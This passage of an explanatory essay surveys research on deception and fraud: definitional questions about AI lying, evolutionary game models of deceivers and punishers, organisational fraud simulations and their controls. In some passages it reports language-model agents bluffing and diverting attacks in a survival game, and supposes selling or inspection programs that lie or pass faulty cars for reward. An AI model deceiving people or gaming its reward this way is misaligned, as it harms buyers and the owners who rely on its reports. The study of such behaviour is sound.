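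Role-play is a harder problem for the experiments than for the definitions. A model that plays a villain in a story deceives nobody if the reader knows it is fiction. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play, but some of their prompts gave the model a persona, and they built the intent to mislead into the situations without testing for it. When they later asked GPT-4o outside its persona whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 84% of the time. This suggests that it could recognise its statements as false, but not that it had made them to mislead. A researcher could tell the model that its audience already believes the claim and see whether the model still makes the claim, although the explosives example shows how such a change can go wrong.

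Defenders of functional and behavioural definitions reply that outsiders can test only an agent's behaviour and its causes. People infer one another's intentions in much the same way. This is a good reason to use such tests, but they are fallible, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not always reveal beliefs and intentions. The functional view has also gained support in the study of human deception. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) began as a defence of the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation, but Artiga and Paternotte's arguments helped to change its author's mind.

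The best definition of deception depends partly on its use. A marketplace operator compensating misled buyers has little reason to care whether a selling program lied from habit or to make a sale. The difference matters if the operator wants to predict what the program will do next. A program that lies about gearboxes to make sales may invent a new lie once buyers start testing them, while one with a fixed habit will keep repeating the old lie.

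## What happens when deception spreads through a population of agents?

A selling program that habitually misleads buyers harms the buyers it meets, but if other programs copy the habit because it is profitable, the whole market changes. Researchers study this with simulations in which each agent follows a strategy until it copies another agent's. The agents need no beliefs or intentions, and deception is a strategy that survives if it earns more than the alternatives.

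### A database that anyone can use

Suppose five buyers' agents share a database of car inspections. An inspection costs the agent that orders it 1, and the report is worth 3 to the group, which shares the benefit equally. If all five contribute, each receives 3 and nets 2. If one withholds, each agent receives 2.4, so the four contributors net 1.4 and the agent that withheld nets 2.4. A contribution costs 1 but returns only 0.6 to the agent that makes it, so every agent gains by withholding, whatever the others do. But if all five withhold, nobody gets anything. This is a public goods game, and an agent that takes a share without contributing is a free-rider. An agent can free-ride openly, by adding no report, or deceptively, by adding an invented one.

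Strategies spread by imitation and mutation. In imitation, an agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may switch to the other's strategy. *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) uses a common formula for this. If the other agent earns Δ more, the probability of switching is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*Δ)), where *s* is the strength of imitation. The paper sets *s* to 10, so an agent has a 73% chance of copying a neighbour that earns 0.1 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 0.1 less. If *s* is infinite, agents always copy a strategy that earns more and never one that earns less. In mutation, an agent occasionally picks a strategy at random, which can bring back one that has died out.

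Many of these models also let agents leave the game for a small fixed payoff. When free-riders have ruined the pool, agents do better by leaving. Once most agents have left, a few cooperators can do well together, until free-riders return to exploit them. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* compares this cycle to rock–paper–scissors and notes that its periods of cooperation are short.

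### Punishers, deceivers and interrogators

Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, added deception to a game of this kind. They simulated 100 agents that play in groups of five, with the same contribution of 1 and multiplier of 3 as in the database example. The agents can follow these strategies:

- Cooperators contribute and pay a small tax to support those who punish.
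- Defectors openly contribute nothing.
- Loners stay out and receive 0.3.
- Peer-punishers contribute and then fine each defector in their group. A fine costs the defector 0.7 and the punisher 0.7.
- Pool-punishers contribute and pay 0.7 towards punishment before each round, whether or not anyone defects.
- Deceivers contribute nothing but look like cooperators, so ordinary punishers leave them alone.
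- Interrogators contribute, question apparent cooperators and punish the deceivers they catch.
- Peer-hybrids interrogate and also punish defectors as peer-punishers do. Pool-hybrids interrogate and also punish defectors as pool-punishers do.

The model uses interpersonal deception theory to set the burden of deceiving. A deceiver's mental load is the number of agents that appear to cooperate, multiplied by the share of open defectors and by 1 minus the deceiver's skill. The share of open defectors matters because agents trust one another more when they see little open cheating. Leakage is the number of interrogators multiplied by 1 minus skill and by a penalty of 0.8. Skill is 0.5 in the main simulations.

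Suppose the population consists of 20 cooperators, 30 peer-punishers, 10 interrogators, 20 defectors and 20 deceivers. The load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8 and the leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, which add up to 12. These costs arise only when agents land in the same group, and any two agents do so with a probability of 4/99. The deceiver therefore pays 12 × 4/99, or about 0.48. The same formulas give every strategy's costs:

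| Strategy | What it pays for | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | Load and leakage | 0.48 |
| Defector | Fines from peer-punishers | 0.85 |
| Cooperator | Contribution and tax | 1.02 |
| Peer-punisher | Contribution and fining defectors, less a share of the tax | 1.56 |
| Interrogator | Contribution, questioning and punishing deceivers, less a share of the tax | 2.00 |

All agents receive the same share of the pool, so the deceivers, who spend the least, earn the most, and the others copy them. Interrogators, the only agents that can stop deceivers, earn the least.

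### Six games

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six games with different sets of strategies, all of which included cooperators, defectors and loners. Each simulation began with 100 defectors and lasted 100,000 rounds, with a mutation rate of 0.001. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. The table shows the results when imitation was infinitely strong.

| Game | Other strategies present | Most common strategy | All contributors | All free-riders |
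|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-punishers, pool-punishers | Peer-punishers, 99.9% | Over 99% | About 0% |
| 2 | Peer-punishers, pool-punishers, deceivers | Defectors, 32.4% | 19.5% | 61.8% |
| 3 | Pool-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | Defectors, 38.3% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| 4 | Peer-punishers, interrogators, deceivers | Defectors, 34.9% | 20.3% | 59.9% |
| 5 | Pool-hybrids, deceivers | Defectors, 34.5% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
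| 6 | Peer-hybrids, deceivers | Peer-hybrids, 74.2% | 77.0% | 15.9% |

The payoff formulas explain most of this. In a population of only peer-punishers, a single defector would lose 2.8 in fines to save a contribution of 1, so game 1 is stable. But a single deceiver would not be fined, because there are no defectors to make the others suspicious and no interrogators to notice leakage. Deceivers therefore spread in game 2. As they replace the punishers, open defection becomes safe, and defectors do slightly better than deceivers because disguise lowers a deceiver's payoff. This is why defectors, rather than deceivers, are the most common type in games 2 to 5.

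Sarkadi and colleagues' main conclusion is that decentralised investigators who punish both defection and deception can restore cooperation. They base this on the contrast between games 5 and 6. A single deceiver among 99 hybrids of either type would pay 1.6. A peer-hybrid in that population pays about 1.03, because it has almost nobody to question or fine, so the deceiver does worse. A pool-hybrid pays about 1.76, because it contributes 0.7 towards punishment every round, so the deceiver does better.

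The comparison therefore tests how agents pay for enforcement more than who is in charge of it. A real central inspectorate could examine a car once and publish the result for every buyer. In the model, each pool-hybrid pays the full cost of its own investigations, so centralisation brings no such saving.

### How fragile is the recovery?

The recovery in game 6 also needs strong imitation. At a strength of 1,000, which Sarkadi and colleagues call weak or intermediate, only 18.4% of agents were peer-hybrids, and free-riders outnumbered contributors by 49.3% to 27.8%. Results in the other five games hardly changed.

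A very small difference in payoffs may explain this. Suppose one of 100 peer-hybrids becomes a plain cooperator. It loses about 0.02 to the tax. Each hybrid loses the same amount by questioning it but gets back a tiny share of the tax, so the hybrids are ahead by about 0.0002. If imitation is infinitely strong, that lead makes the cooperator switch back and stops any hybrid from copying it. If the agents use the formula given earlier with a strength of 1,000, a hybrid that compares itself with the cooperator still switches 45% of the time. Once there are two cooperators, the hybrids must question both, so cooperators earn more than hybrids and multiply. Because cooperators do not investigate anyone, deceivers can return.

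Skill matters even more. Load and leakage both shrink as skill rises, and reach zero for a perfectly skilled deceiver. Sarkadi and colleagues found that with perfectly skilled deceivers, deception takes over even in game 6. Raising the penalty for deception reduced the number of deceivers in every game with interrogators or hybrids, but it increased total cooperation only in games 5 and 6. In game 5, it did so only when the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its normal value. A higher tax on cooperators helped peer-hybrids in game 6 but made deception more common in game 2, where nobody investigates deceivers.

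The hybrids also question only cooperators and deceivers, not one another, an advantage that real investigators may lack. If a deceiver could pose as an investigator, the hybrids would have to question everybody, which would raise each hybrid's cost from about 1 to about 3. Deceivers would spread again at a cost of 1.6. A market that relies on its members to police one another therefore needs a low-cost way to tell which members are really doing so.

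### The Tragedy of the Digital Commons

In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it. Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi extended the idea to digital information in 2004, and Sarkadi and colleagues warn that deceptive agents could bring about this "Tragedy of the Digital Commons". Agents would exploit the information others share while polluting it with falsehoods, until no agent had a reason to share anything true.

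Their model shows deceivers exploiting the pool of information but not polluting it. A deceiver adds nothing to the pool, just like a defector, and honest contributions keep their full value. In the car database, however, an invented report could lead a buyer to pay for a broken gearbox, and buyers who could not tell true reports from false ones might ignore them all. Deception in a real information commons could therefore do more damage than the model suggests. It could also be easier to stop, since some users would discover the falsehood after being harmed by it and warn others.

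Sarkadi and colleagues give Silk Road, an illegal online drug market, as a real example of decentralised checking. Its members could look up sellers' earlier claims and past deals in public forums, and received rewards for exposing bad sellers. Sarkadi and colleagues also discuss WikiTribune, a news site on which volunteers were to check facts alongside professional journalists. The site failed to build a community, and its founder, Jimmy Wales, blamed its design and turned it into a social network. Silk Road suggests that peer checking can work when buyers risk their own money. WikiTribune's failure fits a weakness of the model's investigators, who do well once they are common but carry a heavy burden while they are few.

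### Cooperation that invites deception

Sarkadi and colleagues start with a society that deception then disrupts. McNally and Jackson (2013) argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* that cooperation itself can give deception an advantage. In their model, conditional cooperators help partners that cooperate and refuse those they recognise as cheats. This makes open cheating unprofitable but rewards cheats that avoid recognition.

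In one of their examples, receiving help adds 1.5 to an agent's payoff, giving help subtracts 0.5, and conditional cooperators mistakenly help 20% of the cheats they recognise. Suppose hiding subtracts 0.2 from a deceiver's payoff. In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone earns 1 per round, and an open defector earns only 0.3. A deceiver that escapes recognition 80% of the time receives help in 84% of its encounters, because it is sometimes recognised but helped by mistake. It earns 0.84 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.06, so deceivers spread. But once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit and still lose 0.2 by hiding, so open defectors replace them and nobody cooperates. If deceivers escaped recognition only half the time, they would earn 0.7, less than the cooperators, and could not spread.

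Deception lasts in this model only if it becomes harder as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson assume that the share of deceivers that cooperators recognise equals the deceivers' share of the population, so when 10% of the population are deceivers, cooperators recognise 10% of them. With the same payoffs, the population then settles at about 68% conditional cooperators and 32% deceivers. Open defectors cannot return, because the cooperators still recognise them.

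McNally and Jackson looked for a similar link in 24 non-human primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, even after allowing for the number of published papers on each species and the relative size of its neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Neocortex size had no significant effect.

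The result supports their hypothesis only weakly. Nearly all the reports are anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson stress, and the score records only whether a behaviour occurs, not how often. More cooperative animals may also simply interact more, giving observers more chances to see deception. The reports did not have to show that an animal intended to mislead, only that another animal was likely to misinterpret its act, to the actor's advantage.

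### Cheats that pay to hide

Szolnoki and Perc studied a similar trio of strategies on a square grid, where each agent plays with its four neighbours and can copy only their strategies. Two cooperating agents get 1 each. In the milder version of the game, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 1.3 and the cooperator loses 0.3. Conditional cooperators recognise open defectors with some probability. Deceivers always fool them, but a fee is deducted from the deceivers' payoff in every encounter.

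When recognition is good and the fee is low, the three strategies displace one another in a cycle across the grid. Cooperators displace open defectors, and deceivers displace cooperators. Open defectors displace deceivers because a disguise is useless against an agent that never cooperates. A higher fee can therefore make deceivers more common. It hurts them at first, but it hurts open defectors, their main rivals, more. Once the open defectors have died out, raising the fee further reduces deception. Above a fee of about 0.4, only cooperators survive, provided they recognise open defectors at least 27% of the time.

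At a fee of 0.2, better recognition of open defectors reduces their numbers but, also unexpectedly, leaves the share of cooperators almost unchanged, because deceivers take the defectors' place. The reverse happened in Sarkadi and colleagues' simulations, where replacing the peer-punishers of game 2 with the interrogators of game 3 cut the share of deceivers from 29.4% to 21.1% but raised the share of defectors from 32.4% to 38.3%. A market that acts against only one form of cheating may just push its members towards another.

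In Szolnoki and Perc's model, conditional cooperators and deceivers can coexist without open defectors on a grid, where cooperators survive in clusters, but not when every agent can meet every other. In McNally and Jackson's model, cooperators survive without clusters because they get better at recognising deceivers. Observing a stable mixture of cooperators and deceivers in a real market would therefore not show which explanation was right.

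### When ignorance earns more than expertise

Deceivers can also profit by concealing what they don't know. Staab and Caminada's *On the Profitability of Incompetence* simulates consultants who sell advice to clients who cannot check whether it is true. The model represents knowledge as a chain of arguments, each defeating the one before. For example, the first argument might be that a bank is near bankruptcy because of bad investments, the second that the state has promised to save it, and the third that the state cannot afford to. New arguments appear in every round, and consultants pay for each one they learn.

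Well-informed consultants buy every argument as soon as it appears, while ill-informed ones buy two more only when they meet a client who knows at least as much as they do. Clients choose consultants by price and reputation. A consultant's reputation suffers only when a client finds that the consultant knows no more than the client. A consultant with *G* good reports and *B* bad ones has a score of (*G* + 1) / (*G* + *B* + 2), so eight good reports and two bad give 0.75.

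The ill-informed strategy earned more when knowledge changed quickly or when clients cared mainly about price. When eight new arguments appeared per round, being well informed was generally unprofitable, however much weight clients gave to reputation. This happened even though all clients reported honestly and shared every report. The reports were accurate, but they measured only whether a consultant knew more than its clients, so an ill-informed consultant could still get good reports from clients who knew little.

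The model fixed the number of each type of consultant, so it shows which strategy is profitable but not how it spreads. However, incompetence generally became relatively more profitable when more consultants were incompetent, unless knowledge changed slowly. If consultants copied their more successful rivals, incompetence could reinforce itself. Staab and Caminada compare their result with the criticism of credit rating agencies after the financial crisis, but note that there are few such agencies, whereas their simulation had many consultants.

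### From conditions to rates

Population models are better at identifying the conditions for deception than at predicting how common it will be. In McNally and Jackson's model, raising the cost of hiding from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the share of deceivers from 32% to 19%. Deceivers coexist with other agents at both values, but their share depends on a cost that nobody has measured. The 29.4% share of deceivers in Sarkadi and colleagues' second game is just as dependent on that game's settings. It is also an average over many simulations, so no single population need have settled at that share.

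Sarkadi and colleagues suggest calibrating their model with data on how unevenly lying is spread among people. Such data would rule out some settings, but several combinations of skill, penalty and imitation could probably produce the same pattern. To apply the model to an online market, a researcher would also need to know how often operators copy a rival's program and how often they try something new. If thousands of agents run on the same language model, one update could change all of them at once, and a model of individual agents imitating each other does not represent this.

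Modellers also decide in advance what counts as deception. Most include only selfish deceivers, but Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, simulated both selfish and well-meant lies. Selfish lies broke social networks into fragments, while white lies could help to form larger and better-connected ones. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, model the evolution of lies, bullshit and deception as distinct forms of dishonesty. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* lets the depth of agents' reasoning evolve. No strategy in the public goods game involves a position of trust, so that model cannot explain fraud inside a firm.

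Language-model agents can invent forms of deception that a modeller did not include. In the survival game from *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, most dishonest announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack but did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked a different target from the one it had named. Permission to lie doubled the rate of diversions from 17% to 34%. It had little effect on backstabbing, in which an agent promises peace and then attacks, although backstabbing is closest to what deceivers do in the population models. Giving agents a memory of their neighbours also had little effect on the overall rate of deception, so memory alone evidently did not turn them into conditional cooperators that make deception unprofitable.

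## Why does fraud take hold in some organisations and not in others?

Organisations give their members positions of trust, which the population models leave out. A car dealership, for example, relies on an inspector to reject unsafe cars and on a cashier to record what customers pay. Researchers who study fraud in organisations ask why people abuse these positions, and why the abuse stays rare in some firms but becomes routine in others.

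### Delegation, the fraud triangle and normal wrongdoing

Any organisation with employees has to trust them with its accounts, money or stock (KPMG, 2023), which makes it vulnerable to fraud. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as the dealership's owner, delegates a task to someone who has different interests and knows more about the work.

Suppose the owner pays the inspector $40 per certificate and sees only the certificates. A proper inspection takes effort that the inspector values at $30, so the inspector gains $30 by certifying a car without looking at it. A higher fee does not by itself remove this gain, because the inspector receives the fee either way. If the owner discovers one false certificate in ten, the penalty must exceed $300 for honest work to pay better.

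Many people stay honest even when they would gain by cheating. According to the fraud triangle, a theory that grew out of Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers, people commit fraud when they have a motive, an opportunity and an attitude that excuses the act. A car inspector, for example, might have debts, know that nobody rechecks the cars, and feel underpaid. Freeman (2026), in *Organisational scale and fraud volatility*, notes that Cressey never used the term "fraud triangle" and that at least nineteen theories descend from his work. Freeman mainly criticises these theories for concentrating on the individual and largely ignoring the organisation.

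*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes how a whole group can come to take wrongdoing for granted. A corrupt act becomes part of the routine (institutionalisation), people develop self-serving justifications for it (rationalisation), and newcomers learn to accept both (socialisation). Each process reinforces the others. At the dealership, an inspector might pass a faulty car at the end of a bad month. Managers then set sales targets that assume every car will pass, the staff tell one another that buyers can always complain, and a new inspector learns that failing a car causes trouble.

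In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand explains that most people involved in corruption do not set out to be corrupt, and that the behaviour "creeps up on people". But wrongdoing can also be part of the business from the start. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a firm where, since its founding, employees had treated lying as a normal part of the job and as essential to the firm's commercial success.

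### One period in an office of five

Davis and Pesch (2013), in *Fraud dynamics and controls in organizations*, built a simulation that combines the fraud triangle with the spread of attitudes between colleagues. A simulated employee commits fraud (F) exactly when it perceives an opportunity (O), has a motive (M) and considers fraud acceptable (A):

O ∧ M ∧ A ↔ F

An employee becomes honest again if it loses its motive, its perceived opportunity or the attitude that permits fraud. Each employee has a fixed, randomly chosen set of co-workers and its own probability of having a motive. The probability of perceiving an opportunity is the same for everyone because it represents the strength of the organisation's controls. An employee changes its attitude for reasons outside work with probability *p*, and adopts the attitude of a co-worker it observes with probability *q*.

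Each period has four steps:

1. The program determines at random who has a motive and who perceives an opportunity.
2. Each employee may change its attitude spontaneously, with probability *p*.
3. The program pairs employees with co-workers at random, and an employee that observes a different attitude adopts it with probability *q*.
4. Every employee with a motive, an opportunity and a pro-fraud attitude commits fraud.

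Davis and Pesch illustrate this with five employees. At the start, none accepts fraud or has a motive, but all perceive an opportunity.

| Employee | Co-workers | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.4% | 90% |
| 2 | None | 2.9% | 59% |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 3.2% | 51% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 3.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.1% | 89% |

Suppose employee 1 comes to accept fraud for reasons outside work, and employee 4 then observes employee 1 and adopts the same attitude. If the program pairs these two, the chance of both events is 0.024 × 0.53, or about 1.3%. Both employees now accept fraud and perceive an opportunity, but neither has a motive, so nobody commits fraud. With a motive as well, such as an unexpected medical bill, employee 4 would have committed fraud.

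In the next period, employee 3 may adopt employee 4's dishonest attitude, or employee 4 may observe employee 3 and return to honesty. The dishonest attitude can spread to employee 5 only through employee 3. It cannot spread to employee 2, which has no co-workers and can change its attitude only on its own.

### Stable fraud and sudden swings

In their main experiments, Davis and Pesch simulated ten organisations of 100 employees over 15,000 periods. They first gave everyone a permanent motive and opportunity, so that only attitudes mattered. They drew *p* at random between 0 and 0.5% for each employee and varied the average *q* from 5% to 95%.

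Two classes of organisation emerged. When the average *q* was below about 30%, the number of fraudsters stayed fairly close to half the staff. When it was higher, almost everyone was honest for a long time, then almost everyone committed fraud, and later the organisation swung back. Both classes averaged about 50 fraudsters, but the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, rose from 13.5 at a *q* of 5% to 35.3 at 95%. The change from one class to the other was gradual, and the employees' initial attitudes made no lasting difference.

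A rough calculation shows why the boundary lies near 30%. Among 100 honest employees with an average *p* of 0.25%, an average of 0.25 employees per period spontaneously come to accept fraud. A lone fraudster sees only honest colleagues, so it returns to honesty with a probability of about *q* per period. If *q* is well above 0.25, lone fraudsters disappear faster than new ones appear, and the organisation stays honest until a chance run of copying spreads fraud through it. An organisation of fraudsters likewise stays fraudulent until a chance run of copying spreads honesty. If *q* is well below 0.25, spontaneous changes keep the two attitudes mixed.

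The average of 50 fraudsters follows from assuming that everyone has a motive and an opportunity, and that honesty and fraud are equally easy to copy, so it is not a forecast. The more useful result is that when an organisation's level of fraud swings up and down, an auditor who finds almost none has learned little about the next year.

### Which controls work where?

Davis and Pesch then tested four interventions, one at a time. The table shows the number of fraudsters out of 100 at the strongest setting of each.

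| Intervention | Average, *q* = 5% | Maximum, *q* = 5% | Average, *q* = 95% | Maximum, *q* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 91 | 51.0 | 100 |
| Tighter controls (50% perceive an opportunity) | 25.2 | 58 | 25.5 | 68 |
| Tone at the top (6 honest managers) | 27.1 | 64 | 3.4 | 70 |
| Ethics training (fraud is 25% less likely to be copied) | 24.6 | 68 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Detection and dismissal (up to 20% per period) | 1.7 | 13 | 2.7 | 65 |

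Tighter controls halve average fraud in both classes of organisation because they halve the chance that a willing employee perceives an opportunity. They do not change attitudes, so in organisations where fraud rises and falls, it still does so at the same times, but with lower peaks.

**Tone at the top** means honest managers who never change their attitude and have twice as much influence as other colleagues. One such manager lowers the average from 51.0 to 15.4 in an organisation with a *q* of 95%, but only from 50.4 to 42.5 where *q* is 5%. Even six managers do not prevent brief outbreaks in the swinging class. If the managers are all dishonest, fraud becomes the usual state. Davis and Pesch cite a newspaper report that bribes were so widely accepted at Siemens that they appeared in its accounts like any other expense.

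Davis and Pesch model **ethics training** as making employees less likely to copy a fraudster than an honest colleague. At the strongest setting, an employee with a *q* of 50% adopts an honest attitude half the time but a pro-fraud one only 37.5% of the time. Even a slight bias has a large effect where employees copy one another often, because it applies each time they copy. When pro-fraud attitudes are only 5% less likely to spread, the average falls from 51.0 to 5.5 at a *q* of 95%, but only from 50.4 to 44.4 at a *q* of 5%. Ethics training is the only intervention that ends outbreaks in swinging organisations, but Davis and Pesch assume, rather than show, that training creates this bias.

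**Detection and dismissal** work well on average in both classes. Each dismissed fraudster is replaced by a new employee with random characteristics. The chance of dismissal falls as fraud spreads, because colleagues who are also cheating help to hide it, so dismissal is least effective in large outbreaks. At the strongest setting, a fraudster has a 16% chance of dismissal per period when there are 20 fraudsters, a 4% chance when there are 80, and no chance when every employee is a fraudster.

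A manager choosing between ethics training and dismissal would need to know how readily staff copy one another, but Davis and Pesch have no direct measurements of this. As indirect evidence that it varies, they cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants obeyed fully at Yale University and 48% in an office building in Bridgeport. Their model also leaves out deterrence, so dismissing one fraudster does not discourage the others, and it counts fraudsters rather than the money lost.

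### From copying to norms

Eckert and Meyer (2024), in *Fraud Dynamics and Controls in Organizations*, rebuilt the simulation and reproduced most of the findings. Without interventions, the average number of fraudsters ranged from 49.0 to 50.4, compared with 47.8 to 52.4 in the original, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Ethics training again worked best at a high *q*, leaving 0.7 fraudsters, and poorly at a *q* of 5%, leaving 26.9. Dismissal left 1.2 at a *q* of 5% and 2.3 at 95%. The original results therefore follow from the model's rules, but the replication does not show that employees follow those rules.

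Eckert and Meyer next replaced the copying rule with a social norm. Employees estimate how many of their colleagues are honest and stay honest themselves if the number is above a personal threshold. Fraud became less volatile, and only some of the results about interventions still held. According to *Fraud Dynamics and Controls in Organizations*, this makes fraud less likely to spread but harder to eradicate. Dismissal remained highly effective in all but one of the conditions they studied, and tighter controls helped in all of them. These two interventions are therefore the safer choice for a manager who does not know how attitudes spread among the staff.

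Small differences in people's thresholds for staying honest can determine whether fraud spreads. In a hypothetical office of eleven people, one always commits fraud. Another stays honest only if all ten colleagues are honest, another needs at least nine honest colleagues, another eight, and so on down to one. The person who needs ten sees only nine and starts cheating. The person who needs nine now sees only eight and does the same, and the process continues until all eleven are cheating. If the person who needs ten needed only nine, nobody would follow the original fraudster.

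Eckert, Meyer and Stindt (2025), in *Combining vignette surveys with agent-based modeling*, measured such thresholds with vignettes, short stories about invented people that make it easier to ask about sensitive subjects. One vignette, which they also describe in *Strengthening Public Governance in Democracies*, concerns Laura, an accountant who has to record a transaction in the correct period. Respondents said how many of her ten colleagues Laura would have to believe had recorded transactions correctly before she would do the same. The researchers used the answers to two such vignettes to set the simulated employees' thresholds. The two sets of answers differed only slightly, but in the simulation fraud stayed limited with one set and took over the organisation with the other.

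The same team also varied how much employees knew about one another. Some relied on slowly updated impressions of close colleagues, while others had accurate information about the whole organisation. When there were few fraudsters at the start, fraud remained limited whatever employees knew. With more fraudsters, organisations with accurate information did better, but beyond a certain point information made little difference.

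This version of the model has a better empirical basis than the original because it uses survey data instead of invented values of *q*. But people may misjudge what they would need to see before joining in a fraud, especially when they answer on behalf of a fictional accountant. The results are so sensitive that a small bias in the answers could change the prediction from fraud that stays contained to fraud that takes over the organisation.

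### Do large organisations have more volatile fraud?

Davis and Pesch simulated only 100 employees because larger organisations would have taken too much computing time. Freeman, at the University of Portsmouth, ran 9,000 simulations with between 25 and 6,400 employees, and also varied how densely co-workers were connected and how susceptible they were to social influence. At the start, each employee has a 50% chance of having a motive, and the same chance of having an opportunity and a pro-fraud attitude, so about 12.5% have all three.

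The average number of fraudsters grew in proportion to the size of the organisation. The standard deviation of that number over time grew faster, by a factor of about 2.6 for each doubling in size. An organisation of 100 would have about 12 fraudsters on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. One of 3,200 would have about 392, with a standard deviation of 124, compared with about 35 if the standard deviation had grown in proportion to size. Freeman concludes that fraud in large organisations is less predictable, but no more common per employee.

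The average follows almost directly from the starting conditions. Motives and opportunities stay fixed, and copying favours neither honesty nor fraud, so the expected share remains 12.5% at any size.

The result for volatility probably also depends on Freeman's decision to remove spontaneous changes of attitude. Without them, nothing can change once all connected employees agree. An organisation of 100 in which employees copy half of what they observe would probably reach agreement within a few hundred of the 10,000 rounds, whereas one of 3,200 would take several thousand. Much of the difference in volatility between large and small organisations may therefore arise because the small ones stop changing early. Freeman's regression supports this explanation. According to its coefficients, greater susceptibility goes with lower volatility in organisations of fewer than about 2,400 employees,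 as one would expect if faster copying makes them stop changing sooner.

With spontaneous changes, size could have the opposite effect. If Davis and Pesch's organisation had 1,000 employees and the same average *p*, there would be an average of 2.5 spontaneous changes of attitude per period. Copying could not remove new attitudes that quickly even at a *q* of 100%, so this rough calculation suggests that the swings between extremes would disappear. Freeman presents the study as exploratory and did not fit it to real data. Researchers should repeat it with spontaneous changes restored before applying its result to real firms.

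### Evidence from the frauds that people find

Real data cannot easily settle these disagreements, because they cover only the frauds that somebody found. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $104,000, while the average was $1,457,000, because a few cases were enormous. Fraud examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but this is an expert opinion rather than a measurement.

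ACFE also found that organisations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and detected fraud sooner. This is evidence about how controls limit a fraud that has already begun, but not about how many frauds they prevent. If one dealership detects 8 of its 10 frauds and another detects 4 of its 20, the first appears to have twice as much fraud as the second, although it has half as much.

Evidence on size has the same problem. In a UK survey that Freeman cites, 37% of businesses with a turnover above £1 million reported fraud, compared with 27% of smaller ones. Larger businesses may have more fraud, or they may be better at finding it.

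When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to be discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate how many frauds normally escape detection. For example, if scrutiny reveals fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients but only 1% of comparable firms have a known fraud, then normal detection finds at most a third of cases. It may find fewer, since even the extra scrutiny can miss some.

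Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of corporate frauds are detected, and conclude that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year. This estimate holds only if Arthur Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. It covers only firms that mislead investors, so it doesn't measure theft by employees.

Evidence that misconduct spreads depends less on detected fraud. Freeman cites a study of 35 work groups in which people behaved worse when their co-workers did, and another in which nurses became more likely to break rules after sharing shifts with colleagues who broke them. These findings support the general idea of social influence, but they do not show whether people copy single colleagues, as in Davis and Pesch's simulation, or respond to the share of colleagues who misbehave, as in Eckert and Meyer's. This difference affects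 which controls work.

### What carries over to artificial agents?

The principal-agent problem applies directly to programs. An owner who delegates inspections to a program may see only its certificates, just as with a human inspector. The conflict of interest has a different source, because a program has no debts. But if its designer rewards it for each car it passes, it has an incentive to pass faulty ones. Its opportunity for fraud, like a human inspector's, depends on what it can access and which of its actions somebody checks.

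Rationalisation, the third part of the fraud triangle, is harder to apply to programs. According to *Business as usual*, rationalisations let employees neutralise regret about corrupt acts. A program that feels no regret does not need an excuse, so its behaviour might depend only on motive and opportunity. In Davis and Pesch's terms, A would always be present, and changing attitudes could not reduce fraud. However, a designer can build or train a program to refuse a profitable fraud, which has the same effect as an honest attitude. It is then useful to ask what makes the program stop refusing, which need not involve self-justification.

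Socialisation has a closer counterpart among artificial agents, because programs that learn from one another's records could pick up a fraudulent routine much as a new inspector does, without any of them judging it acceptable. But they may see only what others do. Davis and Pesch also tried a version of their model in which employees copied actions rather than attitudes, and tighter controls then ended outbreaks even at a high *q*, presumably because willing fraudsters without an opportunity behaved honestly and their colleagues copied them. Restricting access might therefore reduce fraud among artificial agents more than the main results suggest.

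Dismissal might do less to reduce fraud among programs than among the simulated employees. In the simulation, each new hire has a randomly chosen attitude, but an operator that shuts down a fraudulent program and starts another copy gets an identical replacement. Dismissal then helps only if the replacement is different, for example because the operator has retrained it or changed its instructions.

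## Which rules and institutions make it harder for agents to cheat?

A dealership can dismiss an inspector or retrain a program, but it has no such power over a supplier in another country. Companies that trade with strangers therefore use procedures in which each side must prove what it has done before the other pays or delivers. Online markets also rely on auction rules, reputation scores and explicit lists of duties.

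### Paying against documents

Suppose an exporter wants its money before it ships a crate of gearboxes, and the importer wants the gearboxes before it pays. If the importer pays in advance, it bears the risk that the exporter ships nothing. If the exporter ships first, it bears the risk that the importer never pays. The documentary credit, or letter of credit, is a compromise that gives each side some protection, as Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, explains. Ex-Im Bank's *How Does A Letter of Credit Work and What Is It?* (2014) and Lee, Bons and Wagenaar, in *Pattern-directed Auditing of Inter-organisational Trade Procedures*, describe roughly these steps:

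1. The two companies sign a contract, and the importer asks its bank for a letter of credit.
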